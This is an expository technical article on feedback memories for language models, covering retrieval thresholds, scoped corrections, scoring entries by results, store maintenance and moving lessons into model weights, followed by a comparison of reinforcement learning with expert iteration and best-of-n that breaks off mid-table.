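Users often can't correct a model's answer because they don't know the right one. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 output its interpretation of each request before the answer, so that users could correct the interpretation without knowing the answer.

Suppose a user asks GPT-3, "What word is similar to good?" and it replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". Even a user who can't think of a synonym can see that GPT-3 looked for a word with a similar sound. The user explains that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning", and the program stores this explanation with the original question as its key.

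Later, someone asks, "What word is similar to surprised?" The program finds the earlier question, which is similar enough to count as a match, and adds the explanation to the new question as a clarification. GPT-3 then replies that the synonym of "surprised" is "amazed". Nobody trained GPT-3 to do this, but the prompt also contains a few worked examples of questions with clarifications that show how to use one.

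GPT-3 could describe the request wrongly and still answer it correctly, or describe it correctly and answer it wrongly, but Madaan and colleagues found that this was rare in their tasks.

The experiments compared retrieving stored feedback with using GPT-3 alone and with a simpler method that fills the prompt with as much recent feedback as will fit. The lexical questions asked for synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions or example sentences. The scrambling questions asked GPT-3 to recover a word from jumbled letters.

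| Task | No memory | Recent feedback pasted in | Retrieved feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical questions | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Word scrambling | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

These figures measure how often GPT-3 understood the request. Madaan and colleagues didn't score the answers separately, but they report that GPT-3 almost always answered correctly when it had understood. Pasting matched retrieval on word scrambling but made the prompts about three times as expensive.

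Retrieval was also unusually easy here. The lexical questions came from 15 handwritten templates, three for each kind of request, so a few dozen corrections could cover almost every later question. A program simulated the users and gave the right clarification whenever it was due to respond to a mistake, never a wrong or malicious one. With one user at a time, the experiment also avoided conflicts between users, leaks of private information and tampering with the store.

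### When similar errors don't look similar

Ethical judgements were a harder test for the search. In this task, GPT-3 read a description of a situation, stated what it was about and judged whether the behaviour was acceptable. The feedback was a general principle from the dataset, and situations that share a principle can have hardly any words in common. For example, filing a false time sheet at work and telling your parents you're studying while you're at a party both involve lying to authority.

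Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict the principle from a situation. The program then searches for the stored principle closest to the predicted one.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 34.4% |
| Memory, searching with the situation | 38.5% |
| Memory, searching with a guessed principle | 45.2% |

The better retriever accounted for 6.7 of the 10.8 points gained. It needed training on situations paired with principles, which a developer starting with an empty store won't have. A current language model could probably guess the principle from the situation without training, though Madaan and colleagues didn't test this.

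They also examined a sample of cases in which GPT-3's stated understanding didn't match the reference. In 30% of them, the understanding was right but worded differently. In 50%, GPT-3 had focused on an unimportant detail, and in 18% the memory had supplied an irrelevant principle. Bad retrieval also caused 30% of the cases where GPT-3 focused on an unimportant detail. It therefore contributed to about a third of the whole sample, and to nearly half of the cases that weren't just differences in wording.

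### Setting the relevance threshold

The most similar entry in the store may still be irrelevant, so the program uses it only if its key is similar enough to the request to meet a set threshold. If the threshold is too high, the model repeats mistakes that someone has already corrected. If it is too low, the model receives corrections meant for other requests.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 requests need a stored correction, and adding it raises the chance of a good answer to each from 40% to 90%. The other 60 don't need it, and adding it lowers their chance of a good answer from 90% to 60%.

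| Threshold | Needed corrections added | Unneeded corrections added | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 24 | 5 | 80.5 |
| 0.80 | 34 | 15 | 82.5 |
| 0.70 | 38 | 35 | 78.5 |
| No threshold | 40 | 60 | 72 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the program is safe but misses 30 of the 40 requests that need help. At 0.70, it finds nearly all of them but also misleads the model on more than half of the other requests.

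The best setting depends on how much a mistaken match costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an entry applies at a given similarity, $g$ the improvement if it does, and $h$ the damage if it doesn't. Adding the entry helps on average when $pg > (1-p)h$, or

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

Here $g$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.3, so an entry is worth adding if it has more than a 37.5% chance of applying. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 is worthwhile because it adds ten needed corrections and ten unneeded ones, so each added entry has a 50% chance of applying. Lowering it further to 0.70 isn't worthwhile, because it adds four needed corrections and 20 unneeded ones, and the chance falls to 17%. If unneeded corrections did almost no harm, a much lower threshold would be better.

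FBNet and MemPrompt both used a threshold of 0.9, but that value needs checking before it is reused. Semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, have the same matching problem, and their best threshold varies with the embedding model. *MeanCache* (2024) reports a best value of 0.78 for one such model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that a cosine similarity of 0.55 was typical of a question and its nearest neighbour in one embedding model, while even random pairs averaged more than that in another, so a threshold carried over from the first model matched almost everything in the second. It is better to label a few hundred pairs of old and new requests by hand and choose the threshold that gives the most good answers on them.

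### Similar requests that need opposite corrections

No threshold works if the wrong requests score as more similar to an entry's key than the right ones do. For example, an entry might have the key "What word is similar to good?" and the correction "I want a synonym". The similarities below are again invented.

| New request | Similarity to the key | Should the entry apply? |
|---|---|---|
| What word is similar to great? | 0.95 | Yes |
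| What word is unlike good? | 0.92 | No, this user wants an antonym |
| What word is similar to surprised? | 0.89 | Yes |
| What is akin to pretty? | 0.72 | Yes |

Any threshold low enough to retrieve helpful feedback for "surprised" also retrieves feedback to give a synonym when someone asked for the opposite. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule for semantic caches. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. Such pairs are common because adding a condition to a question can completely change the answer while barely changing the question's embedding. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites evidence that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily.

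One way to deal with this is to replace the word in question with a blank in the key. The key becomes "What word is similar to ___?", which removes the misleading overlap on "good". Another is to state in the entry when the feedback applies. "When I ask for 'similar to', I want a synonym" does less harm than "I want a synonym" if the program retrieves it for the wrong request, because the model can recognize that it doesn't apply. A language model can also judge borderline matches before the program uses them, but this requires an extra call.

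A fourth option is a trained classifier. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained one to estimate the probability that a stored correction applies to a new input. If no correction reaches 50%, the original model answers. The training data included questions that a correction should affect even though they are worded quite differently. For example, a correction about who is the UK's prime minister should change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" The data also included near-identical questions that fall outside a correction's scope, such as a question about one warship when the correction is about another. Stephan and colleagues used similar near-scope prompts to test for over-generalisation, and the test set for any feedback memory should include them.

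### When a correction carries over

FBNet and MemPrompt both assume that if two requests lead to similar errors, feedback on one will fix the error in the other. Similarity between requests suggests that the errors will be similar but doesn't guarantee it. A correction helps with a new request when the model would make the same mistake for the same reason and the new user wants the same thing as the earlier one.

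Calculations suit this approach because one faulty method can produce many wrong answers. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into small programs for deriving values from clinical trials. After corrections on 299 questions, its accuracy on derived values in 1,201 other questions rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system hadn't just memorised the answers. The corrections were simulated from reference values, whereas real clinicians would make some mistakes.

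Storing the conditions under which a correction holds can prevent some false matches. In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) give the example of a model that is asked for a database query for people aged at least 18 and writes "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The correction is to use "age >= 18", but the same change would be wrong if the request were for people strictly above 18. Each memory entry therefore records both versions of the query, the evidence that the correction helped, and the condition that the request must include the boundary value. On look-alike tasks designed to trigger the wrong correction, using the memory made results worse in 11.8% of cases with the conditions stored and in 34.2% without them.

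Pu and colleagues' system also lets the model draft an answer before a small network decides whether to use an entry, because a draft that is already right needs no correction. They trained this network with reinforcement learning, though the language model's weights stay fixed. The tasks all had automatic checks, which a preference about tone lacks, so the system could verify each correction before storing it.

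To test whether matching mattered, they assigned stored corrections to the wrong decisions. With one type of agent, correctly matched entries raised the average score by 18.5 points, while shuffled entries lowered it by 1.1. Like shuffling the comments in ILF, this test takes little effort and can be used on any feedback memory.

### Getting the model to follow the entry

Finding the right entry doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with six models on 19 coding tasks based on real cases where users had corrected an agent. The tasks included 29 checks on preferences such as cleaning up temporary files.

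| What the model received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Every rule in the store | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks on the model's work | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules was no better than pasting in all 29. MemPrompt did better than pasting on the lexical questions, but at a time when a prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens. A developer with a few dozen short rules can now put them all in the prompt, with no search threshold to set and no retrieval errors. Retrieval becomes worthwhile when the store is too large to paste in, or when its entries apply to different contexts and would contradict one another if pasted together.

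Even with the right rules in the prompt, the models ignored almost half of the preferences. They sometimes acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plans, then finished the task without following it. The last method adds a checker, either a program or another language model, that compares the work with each rule and asks for a revision if the model broke one. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 29 checks, but a 16-point improvement suggests that developers should test both whether the program retrieved a rule and whether the model followed it.

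Such systems belong to a wider group of agent memories from 2025 and 2026. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how many of these store lessons that models draw from their own attempts. In the main evaluation of TellOnce, simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks, and the researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on new ones. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 39% of the users' preferences with TellOnce, compared with 93% with Mem0 and 100% with no memory. Its task scores hardly changed.

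## Keeping a feedback memory useful as it grows

A few dozen rules fit in a prompt, but a system that writes an entry after every conversation soon has thousands. Some repeat or contradict one another, and some were wrong from the start. Current systems therefore control what gets stored and measure which entries help.

### Writing lessons instead of comments

Most of these systems descend from Reflexion, a 2023 method. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. Three methods from 2025 carry lessons over to other tasks. ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded, then extracts general strategies from both successes and failures. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a document of strategies and code snippets that the model revises as it works through tasks. Repeated rewriting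 can lose details, so Agentic Context Engineering stores short items and adds or edits them individually.

Spark, a commercial system, has unusually strict rules for adding lessons to memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, used it as the memory of a customer-service agent at a simulated bank. The agent records a lesson only after a conversation has ended and it knows whether it succeeded. Each lesson has the form "WHEN the customer does this, THEN do that". The first half must describe something the customer visibly did, so that a later agent can tell similar situations apart. When a verified solution is available, the second half must give its product names, amounts and other decisive values exactly, and a program rejects the entry if any are missing. After a failure without a verified solution, the agent may record only what to avoid, because it doesn't know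 what would have worked.

Spark filters out malicious and low-value entries and merges duplicates into the existing entry as extra evidence. It also prunes old entries and writes more general ones from clusters of related lessons. Agents rate the entries they retrieved, and those ratings affect later rankings. After a failure, the agent must mark as incorrect any entry that supported its actions, however convincing the entry sounded.

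Written lessons aren't always better than stored past attempts. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten memory methods on sequences of tasks. One of the simplest, ExpRAG, stores whole attempts and retrieves the most similar ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG completed 46% of interactive tasks on average. Two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which stores written lessons, completed 29% and 30%, no better than a simple history baseline. On single questions, Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 56% to 58%, against 59% for the model without memory. Wei and colleagues used their own implementations, and Dynamic Cheatsheet's creators might have got better results from it. The results are still a good reason to keep the original attempt alongside each lesson, so that a developer can rewrite a poor lesson or use the attempt instead.

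### The same banking tasks, four times

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer. The agent had to find the right procedure in about 700 policy documents, and a task counted as a success if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The agent went through the full set of tasks four times. The memory started empty, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

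In one condition, the agent's only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. In another, it also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure. The agent without memory could still search the policy documents.

| Feedback stored | Mistral Large, successful attempts | Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | Claude Sonnet 5, successful attempts | Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once |
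|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 | 24.8% | 40 |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 | 39.7% | 62 |

For Mistral Large, a one-bit verdict raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks the model had never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five with verdicts alone.

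Some of those successes would have happened without memory. Mistral Large solved 13 tasks without memory, but it solved eight of them only once in four attempts. If the true success rate on those eight is 25%, a second run without memory would miss two or three of the 13 and, by symmetry, solve about as many new ones. Five new tasks is therefore not much more than chance would produce, but 22 clearly is.

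The corrections contained the solution and the same tasks came back, so much of the improvement comes from looking up a known answer at the right moment. Tablan and colleagues argue that the store holds more than cached answers, because the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time and a second model could also use the lessons. But there was no sign that the lessons helped with different tasks. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the earlier tasks, yet success in that round was about the same with and without memory (5 to 9 tasks out of 97). Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The results are much more encouraging for a help desk that sees the same problems every week than for one that doesn't.

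Corrections also didn't clearly make success more reliable. When Mistral Large solved a task with corrections in memory, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time. Without memory, the figure was 61%, because some tasks are easy. With only verdicts in memory, it was 88%, though that agent had far fewer solutions to retain.

All three authors work for the company that makes Spark. They released their data and code, but ran each condition only once. The feedback was also always correct, whereas a real customer may say a problem is solved when it isn't.

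### Storing failures

An agent that stores everything it does will also retrieve its mistakes. Wei and colleagues measured the effect on ExpRAG, Mem0 and their own method, ReMem, by storing failed attempts as well as successful ones. The table shows each method's success rate before and after this change.

| Method | Environment | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRAG | ALFWorld (household tasks) | 59% → 25% | 74% → 76% |
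| ExpRAG | ScienceWorld (experiments) | 53% → 51% | 46% → 27% |
| Mem0 | ALFWorld | 27% → 25% | 51% → 49% |
| Mem0 | ScienceWorld | 32% → 34% | 37% → 36% |
| ReMem | ALFWorld | 66% → 57% | 92% → 92% |
| ReMem | ScienceWorld | 58% → 50% | 62% → 69% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that unfiltered failures noticeably harm the simpler methods, but the harm varied widely. ExpRAG lost 34 points in one case and nothing in another, and Mem0, which had gained less from its memory, barely changed. ALFWorld has only 134 tasks and ScienceWorld 90, so differences of a few points may be noise. The prompt template already marks each past attempt as a success or a failure, so labels alone don't prevent the problem.

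ReMem shows the model a numbered list of retrieved entries and lets it remove some from its prompt before acting. The model removed 37% of entries on a set of varied science questions but only 11% and 18% on two sets of competition mathematics problems, where past problems were more alike. ReMem helped most in environments where the tasks were similar.

Failures can still be worth keeping, because a failed attempt may have gone wrong only at the last step or may show which obvious approach to avoid. Storing a specific warning, as Spark does, is safer than including the failed attempt in the prompt.

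### Scoring entries by results

Retrieval by similarity finds entries about the right subject, whether or not they help. MemRL, a method described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, therefore gives each entry a usefulness score, $Q$, and updates it whenever the agent uses the entry:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

Here $r$ is the result, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score changes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an entry that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.40 and then 0.32 after two failures, and rises to 0.46 after a success. This is reinforcement learning applied to the choice of entries, and the language model's weights don't change.

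When a request arrives, MemRL first discards entries below a similarity threshold. It then ranks the closest candidates by

$$(1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{similarity}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q},$$

where the hats mean that both quantities have been rescaled to have the same mean and spread. An equal weighting, $\lambda = 0.5$, worked best. Similarity alone kept retrieving entries that looked relevant and didn't help, and $Q$ alone favoured generally successful entries that had little to do with the request.

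Zhang and colleagues ran MemRL for ten passes over five sets of tasks, including programming, database work and difficult exam questions. Average success in the last pass was 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory, 67.9% for ordinary retrieval and 63.1% without memory. They also froze the memory and tested it on new tasks from four of the sets. MemRL reached 79.4%, ordinary retrieval 76.5% and the model without memory 70.9%. Most of the gain on new tasks therefore came from having a memory at all, and the scores added about three points. (Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems.)

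In another comparison, the agent could use only lessons from its own earlier attempts at the same task, much as in Reflexion. Adding lessons from other tasks raised the share of operating-system tasks it solved at least once from 71.4% to 80.4%. On the exam questions, which had little in common with one another, they made almost no difference (61.0% against 60.6%).

The scores are noisy. If an entry leads to success half the time and $\alpha$ is 0.2, its score keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.17, however often the agent uses it, so a gap of 0.1 between two entries is weak evidence that one is more useful. And when the agent retrieves three entries at once, all three get credit for a success that only one of them may have caused.

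### Comparing with no memory

An entry can also have a high $Q$ because it is retrieved for easy requests. In this invented example, only the entry with the lowest score is worth keeping.

| Entry | Success with the entry ($Q$) | Success on the same requests without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 95% | −10 points |
| C | 50% | 20% | +30 points |

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, measure the last column by running the same task with and without memory. They illustrate the problem with an agent that has to buy a waterproof backpack for less than $60. The agent picks one for $49 without memory, but buys one for $89 when a retrieved recommendation is in the prompt.

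UpliftMem evaluates whole sets of entries, because two entries may repeat each other, conflict, or help only in combination. A small model learns to predict how much a set will improve the result. A search starts from an empty set and adds entries that raise the predicted improvement. It can return the empty set if nothing helps.

The agent learns only about the sets it tries, so a good set with a low predicted value may never get a chance. UpliftMem therefore spends some extra runs on alternatives during training. Suppose the predicted difference between two sets is $\mu$, and a test run would typically shift that estimate by $s$. Under a normal approximation, the run improves the expected choice by

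$$s\,\big[\phi(t) - t\,\Phi(-t)\big], \qquad t = |\mu|/s,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $s = 0.2$, a test run is worth about 0.04 when the predicted difference is 0.1 and almost nothing when it is 0.6, because the result is very unlikely to change the choice.

Liang and colleagues held the stored entries fixed to test retrieval separately. Their tests covered when a model should rely on memory, including cases where a remembered claim conflicts with the evidence.

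| Retrieval method | Correct, Qwen3-4B | Correct, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each memory system's own | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| UpliftMem, scoring entries separately | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| UpliftMem, with randomly chosen test runs | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| UpliftMem | 66.5% | 68.8% |

Memory can also make an agent perform worse. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-4B succeeded 38.0% of the time without memory, 35.0% with MemRL, 32.4% with ReasoningBank and 45.6% with UpliftMem. MemRL and ReasoningBank did improve results on household tasks, so a memory system that helps with one kind of task can harm performance on another. These were small models, and Liang and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves.

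Developers can easily run every task with and without the memory in a simulation, but this is awkward with real users. They can get a similar comparison by withholding the memory from a random 5% of requests. With 200 rated answers in each group and a success rate near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only effects of 10 points or more will be clearly distinguishable from chance. This is precise enough to judge the store as a whole and a few common entries, but rare entries need human review.

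### How a store goes wrong

**Old entries.** A correction about a fee becomes wrong when the fee changes, but its text still matches the same questions. In Liang and colleagues' tests of choosing between old and current memories, Qwen3-4B relied on the outdated one 47% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 39% with UpliftMem. Better ranking therefore isn't enough, and outdated entries need an expiry date or an explicit replacement. An outdated entry can usually be recognized because it used to work and has begun to fail. A MemRL score with $\alpha = 0.2$ falls from 0.9 to below 0.5 after three failures in a row, while a lifetime average of 0.9, from 45 successes in 50 uses, would take 41 failures to fall that far.

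**Contradictions.** If two entries recommend different actions for the same request, the answer may depend on which one the search ranks first. Developers can look for such conflicts by listing pairs of entries with similar keys and different instructions. Sometimes one entry is wrong, but often both are right under different conditions, and deleting either would lose correct advice. Tablan and colleagues' agent merges such pairs into one rule with a branch for each condition. The agent must copy both actions exactly and may use only conditions that a later agent can observe.

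**Lessons lost in compression.** Zahn and Chana (2026), cited by Tablan and colleagues, found that compressing a model's context lost 60% of the facts in it and silently dropped restrictions on behaviour. Repeated rewriting increases the loss. A detail with a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty. The new version usually reads well, so reviewing the text won't reveal what is missing. A better check is to save past requests with their corrections and rerun the requests after every clean-up. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that keeps a diagnosis of every past run alongside the general patterns it draws from them, so it doesn't rely on summaries alone.

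When one user asks for bullet points and another hates them, their preferences overwrite each other in a shared store or produce an entry with a middling score that suits neither. Splitting ratings by user reveals the conflict, because the entry will score near 1 for some users and near 0 for others. Preferences should go in a separate store for each user or team, and the shared store should hold only lessons that don't depend on who is asking, such as how a piece of software works.

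**Private information.** A lesson drawn from one customer's conversation can reappear in another's. Tablan and colleagues instruct the agent to use placeholders instead of saving names or account numbers. A model won't follow such an instruction every time, so a program should also scan each entry for private details before saving it. Developers can test this by putting invented names and numbers into trial conversations and then searching the store for them. Each general lesson should also link to the entries it came from, so that when a user's data is deleted, anything derived from it can be deleted too.

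If many people can influence a shared store, someone may add misleading feedback by accident or on purpose. Wei and colleagues list this as a risk but don't test defences. Sensible precautions include recording the source of each entry, limiting who can write to the store, and requiring evidence from more than one source before an entry affects other users. If success falls suddenly after a batch of entries from one source, the batch may be misleading, and maintainers can use the source records to remove all of it.

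### Using one model's memory with another

Text can move between models far more easily than weights can. Tablan and colleagues froze the banking lessons that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had each written with corrections, then gave each model the other's lessons. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's lessons, well above the 17.0% it averaged while building its own store. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's lessons.

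The two gains differ mostly because one store held many more solutions that were new to the other model. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, while Mistral Large had solved only seven that Claude Sonnet 5 never solved without it. With the borrowed lessons, Mistral Large succeeded in 31% of attempts on those 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 32% of attempts on the seven. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on so few tasks. Since the lessons were again tested on the tasks they came from, the experiment shows that one model can follow another's solutions, but it doesn't show that general skill carries over.

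Transfer between models can also fail. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab (2026), which found that a model using another model's memory can do worse than it does with no memory, because the entries contain habits and shortcuts that suit only the model that wrote them.

A learned ranking transfers between models less reliably than its average results suggest. When Liang and colleagues used a scorer trained with one Qwen3 model to choose entries for the other, results changed by an average of 4.1 points in either direction. But on tests of whether a memory applied in the current context, Qwen3-4B did 14.4 points worse with the scorer trained for Qwen3-8B. Some entries will also correct mistakes that a new model no longer makes, so a team that changes its model should test the new one with and without the old store before deploying them together.

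### Moving lessons into the weights

Some lessons are eventually better trained into the model than kept in memory. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and examples from a scripted expert. On ALFWorld, the model completed 29.9% of tasks unaided, 83.6% with similar examples in its prompt and 94.1% after supervised fine-tuning with LoRA.

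The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, which favours fine-tuning, so Ferraz and colleagues also held back whole groups of harder tasks. They fine-tuned the model with retrieved examples in its prompt, so that it learned to use past experience as well as to do the training tasks. They report that this substantially improved results on the held-back tasks. The gains often persisted when the retrieved examples were imperfect, and some agents benefited from their own failed attempts. A team that expects its memory to keep changing may therefore gain more from training the model to use memory entries than from training it on their current contents.

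A lesson is a good candidate for training into the model's weights if it has stayed correct for months, applies to every user and comes up often. Moving it there saves tokens, since a 40-token rule included in a million prompts uses 40 million tokens. Prices, personal preferences and anything a user may ask to delete should stay in the feedback memory, where removing them takes seconds.

To train a lesson into the model, a developer can generate answers with the lesson in the prompt, keep the ones that pass an independent check, and run SFT on them with the lesson removed. The training data should also include near-scope prompts like those Stephan and colleagues used, paired with the model's original answers, so that the lesson doesn't spread to requests where it doesn't belong. The developer then tests the new model with the memory entry switched off. If the model still follows the lesson,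 the entry can leave the active store, but it should stay in an archive with its examples because the next base model won't have learned the lesson.

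## Results of direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

Training without reinforcement learning is simpler, but developers also need to know how much quality they lose by using it. Measuring this requires side-by-side experiments with both kinds of method, which can easily favour one by accident.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should start from the same model, use the same prompts and scorer, and draw about the same number of samples, because sampling takes up a large part of the computing. Matching the number of training steps isn't enough. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which adds automatic prompt rewriting to reinforcement learning, a step took about 60 seconds with reinforcement learning alone and about 100 seconds with the combined method when it didn't reuse samples. With equal numbers of steps, the combined method would get about two-thirds more computing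 time.

Comparisons can easily leave out the samples used to search for a better prompt. *P^2O* (2026), which also improves the prompt and the policy together, sets a good example by counting them. Its prompt search can use at most 10,000 samples per pass through 5,000 problems, including test runs and every call to the model that rewrites the prompt. That is two samples per problem, so the combined method with six answers per problem has the same sample budget as GRPO with eight. The combined method may still use more compute, because some of the rewriting calls go to Kimi-K2, a very large model, and each of those may take far more compute than an answer from the policy.

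For a fair comparison, giving both methods equal tuning matters as much as giving them equal numbers of samples. Researchers usually know their own method best and may run the other with default settings, so they should report how many settings they tried for each.

The compute used to answer users also matters. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so after 1,280 requests it has generated as many extra samples as a GRPO run of 19,200 samples, and every further request adds to that total. This comparison excludes the compute GRPO uses to update the weights.

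Finally, results from tasks with a verifier may not carry over to learning from human preferences. Most recent comparisons use mathematics or puzzles, where over-optimisation is much less of a danger than with a reward model. Even if rejection sampling performs nearly as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics, that doesn't show it can replace RLHF.

### Human preferences

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a well-known comparison of methods for learning from preferences, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with answers. It then collected human comparisons between pairs of the model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and used them to improve the model with several methods. People compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. The study also ran the whole experiment with simulated annotators, language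 models prompted to choose as people would.

| Method | Win rate, human feedback and judges | Win rate, simulated feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | Not tested | 46.8% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT only | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| SFT with a label for preferred answers | Not tested | 32.4% |

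The simulated best-of-n result used 1,024 samples per answer. The human one apparently used 16, although the main results list both under 1,024.

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration is far too large to be due to chance. Its 4.4-point lead over best-of-n is less certain. Expert iteration beat plain SFT by only 1.4 points with human judges, which could easily be noise.

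Expert iteration trains on the answers that best-of-n selects, yet it finished 5.0 points behind best-of-n with human judges and 3.1 points behind in simulation. Fine-tuning on the selected answers therefore captured only part of the benefit of selecting them. Dubois and colleagues describe a single round of sampling and training, whereas Llama 2 went through several rounds, so this test may understate what expert iteration can do.

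Longer answers may account for some of the improvement. The average answer grew from 278 characters after SFT to 570 with best-of-16 and 637 with PPO. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. This preference also helps explain why people rated the PPO model above ChatGPT, which was instructed to stay under 1,000 characters. On a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%.

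Changing the feedback made as much difference as changing the method. In human evaluations, the PPO model trained on feedback from deliberately noisy simulated annotators won 43% of comparisons, and the one trained on feedback from a single consistent GPT-4 judge won 50%. The range across the PPO models, from 43% to 55%, is wider than the gap between PPO and expert iteration, so both methods in a comparison need the same scorer.

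Xu and colleagues' TL;DR experiments lead to a similar conclusion. PPO roughly tied with best-of-n under their pessimistic reward model, but did far worse under an ordinary reward model with no KL penalty. PPO can therefore do much better or much worse than best-of-n, depending on the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty.

### Expert iteration and PPO in mathematics

The ranking of the two methods can reverse when a verifier is available. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on two sets of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. The basic reward was 1 for a correct final answer. They also tried rewarding individual steps and using a reward model, and the PPO figures below come from whichever version did best.

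Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, expert iteration raised accuracy on GSM8K from 41% to 48%, and PPO raised it to 46%. Starting from the pretrained model, expert iteration reached 31% on GSM8K and PPO reached 32%. On SVAMP, expert iteration reached 58% and PPO reached 44%. The pattern was the same for the larger model.

In the runs that started from SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day to train, because PPO needs more memory and so generates answers more slowly and trains in smaller batches.

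Expert iteration used more samples mostly because it was set to draw 96 answers per question in each round. When Havrilla and colleagues reduced this to 4 in the runs that started from the pretrained model, expert iteration needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K and finished a few points lower than before. With equal numbers of samples, PPO would probably have led on GSM8K by a few points. The 14-point difference on SVAMP is harder to explain by sample counts, since the researchers say the two methods needed similar numbers of samples on that test.

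The methods also trained differently. Each round of expert iteration restarted from the pretrained model, which Havrilla and colleagues found essential for the best results, while PPO continued from its starting model and updated a LoRA adapter. PPO also needed careful setup, including a KL penalty to stop the model from collapsing after a hundred or so updates, so a better setup might have changed the ranking of the methods.

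They also tested a third method, which resembles training on praise. They labelled the steps of each solution as good or bad, trained the model on the labelled solutions, and prompted it for good steps at inference. The smaller model reached 45% on GSM8K, below its score with expert iteration. In Dubois and colleagues' simulation, marking preferred answers with a single label did worse than plain SFT. Neither experiment used written comments. Luo and colleagues' model, which did use them, matched GRPO.

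Havrilla and colleagues note that three earlier studies found PPO better than methods like expert iteration at satisfying human preferences. Their own results suggest that this advantage doesn't extend to every task with a reliable reward.

### RAFT and GRPO

Later comparisons mostly use GRPO. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. With both RAFT and GRPO, the current model wrote four new answers to each of 1,024 problems in every round. RAFT trained only on the correct answers. The researchers tuned the batch sizes and learning rate of every method, which makes this one of the fairer tests. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

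| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
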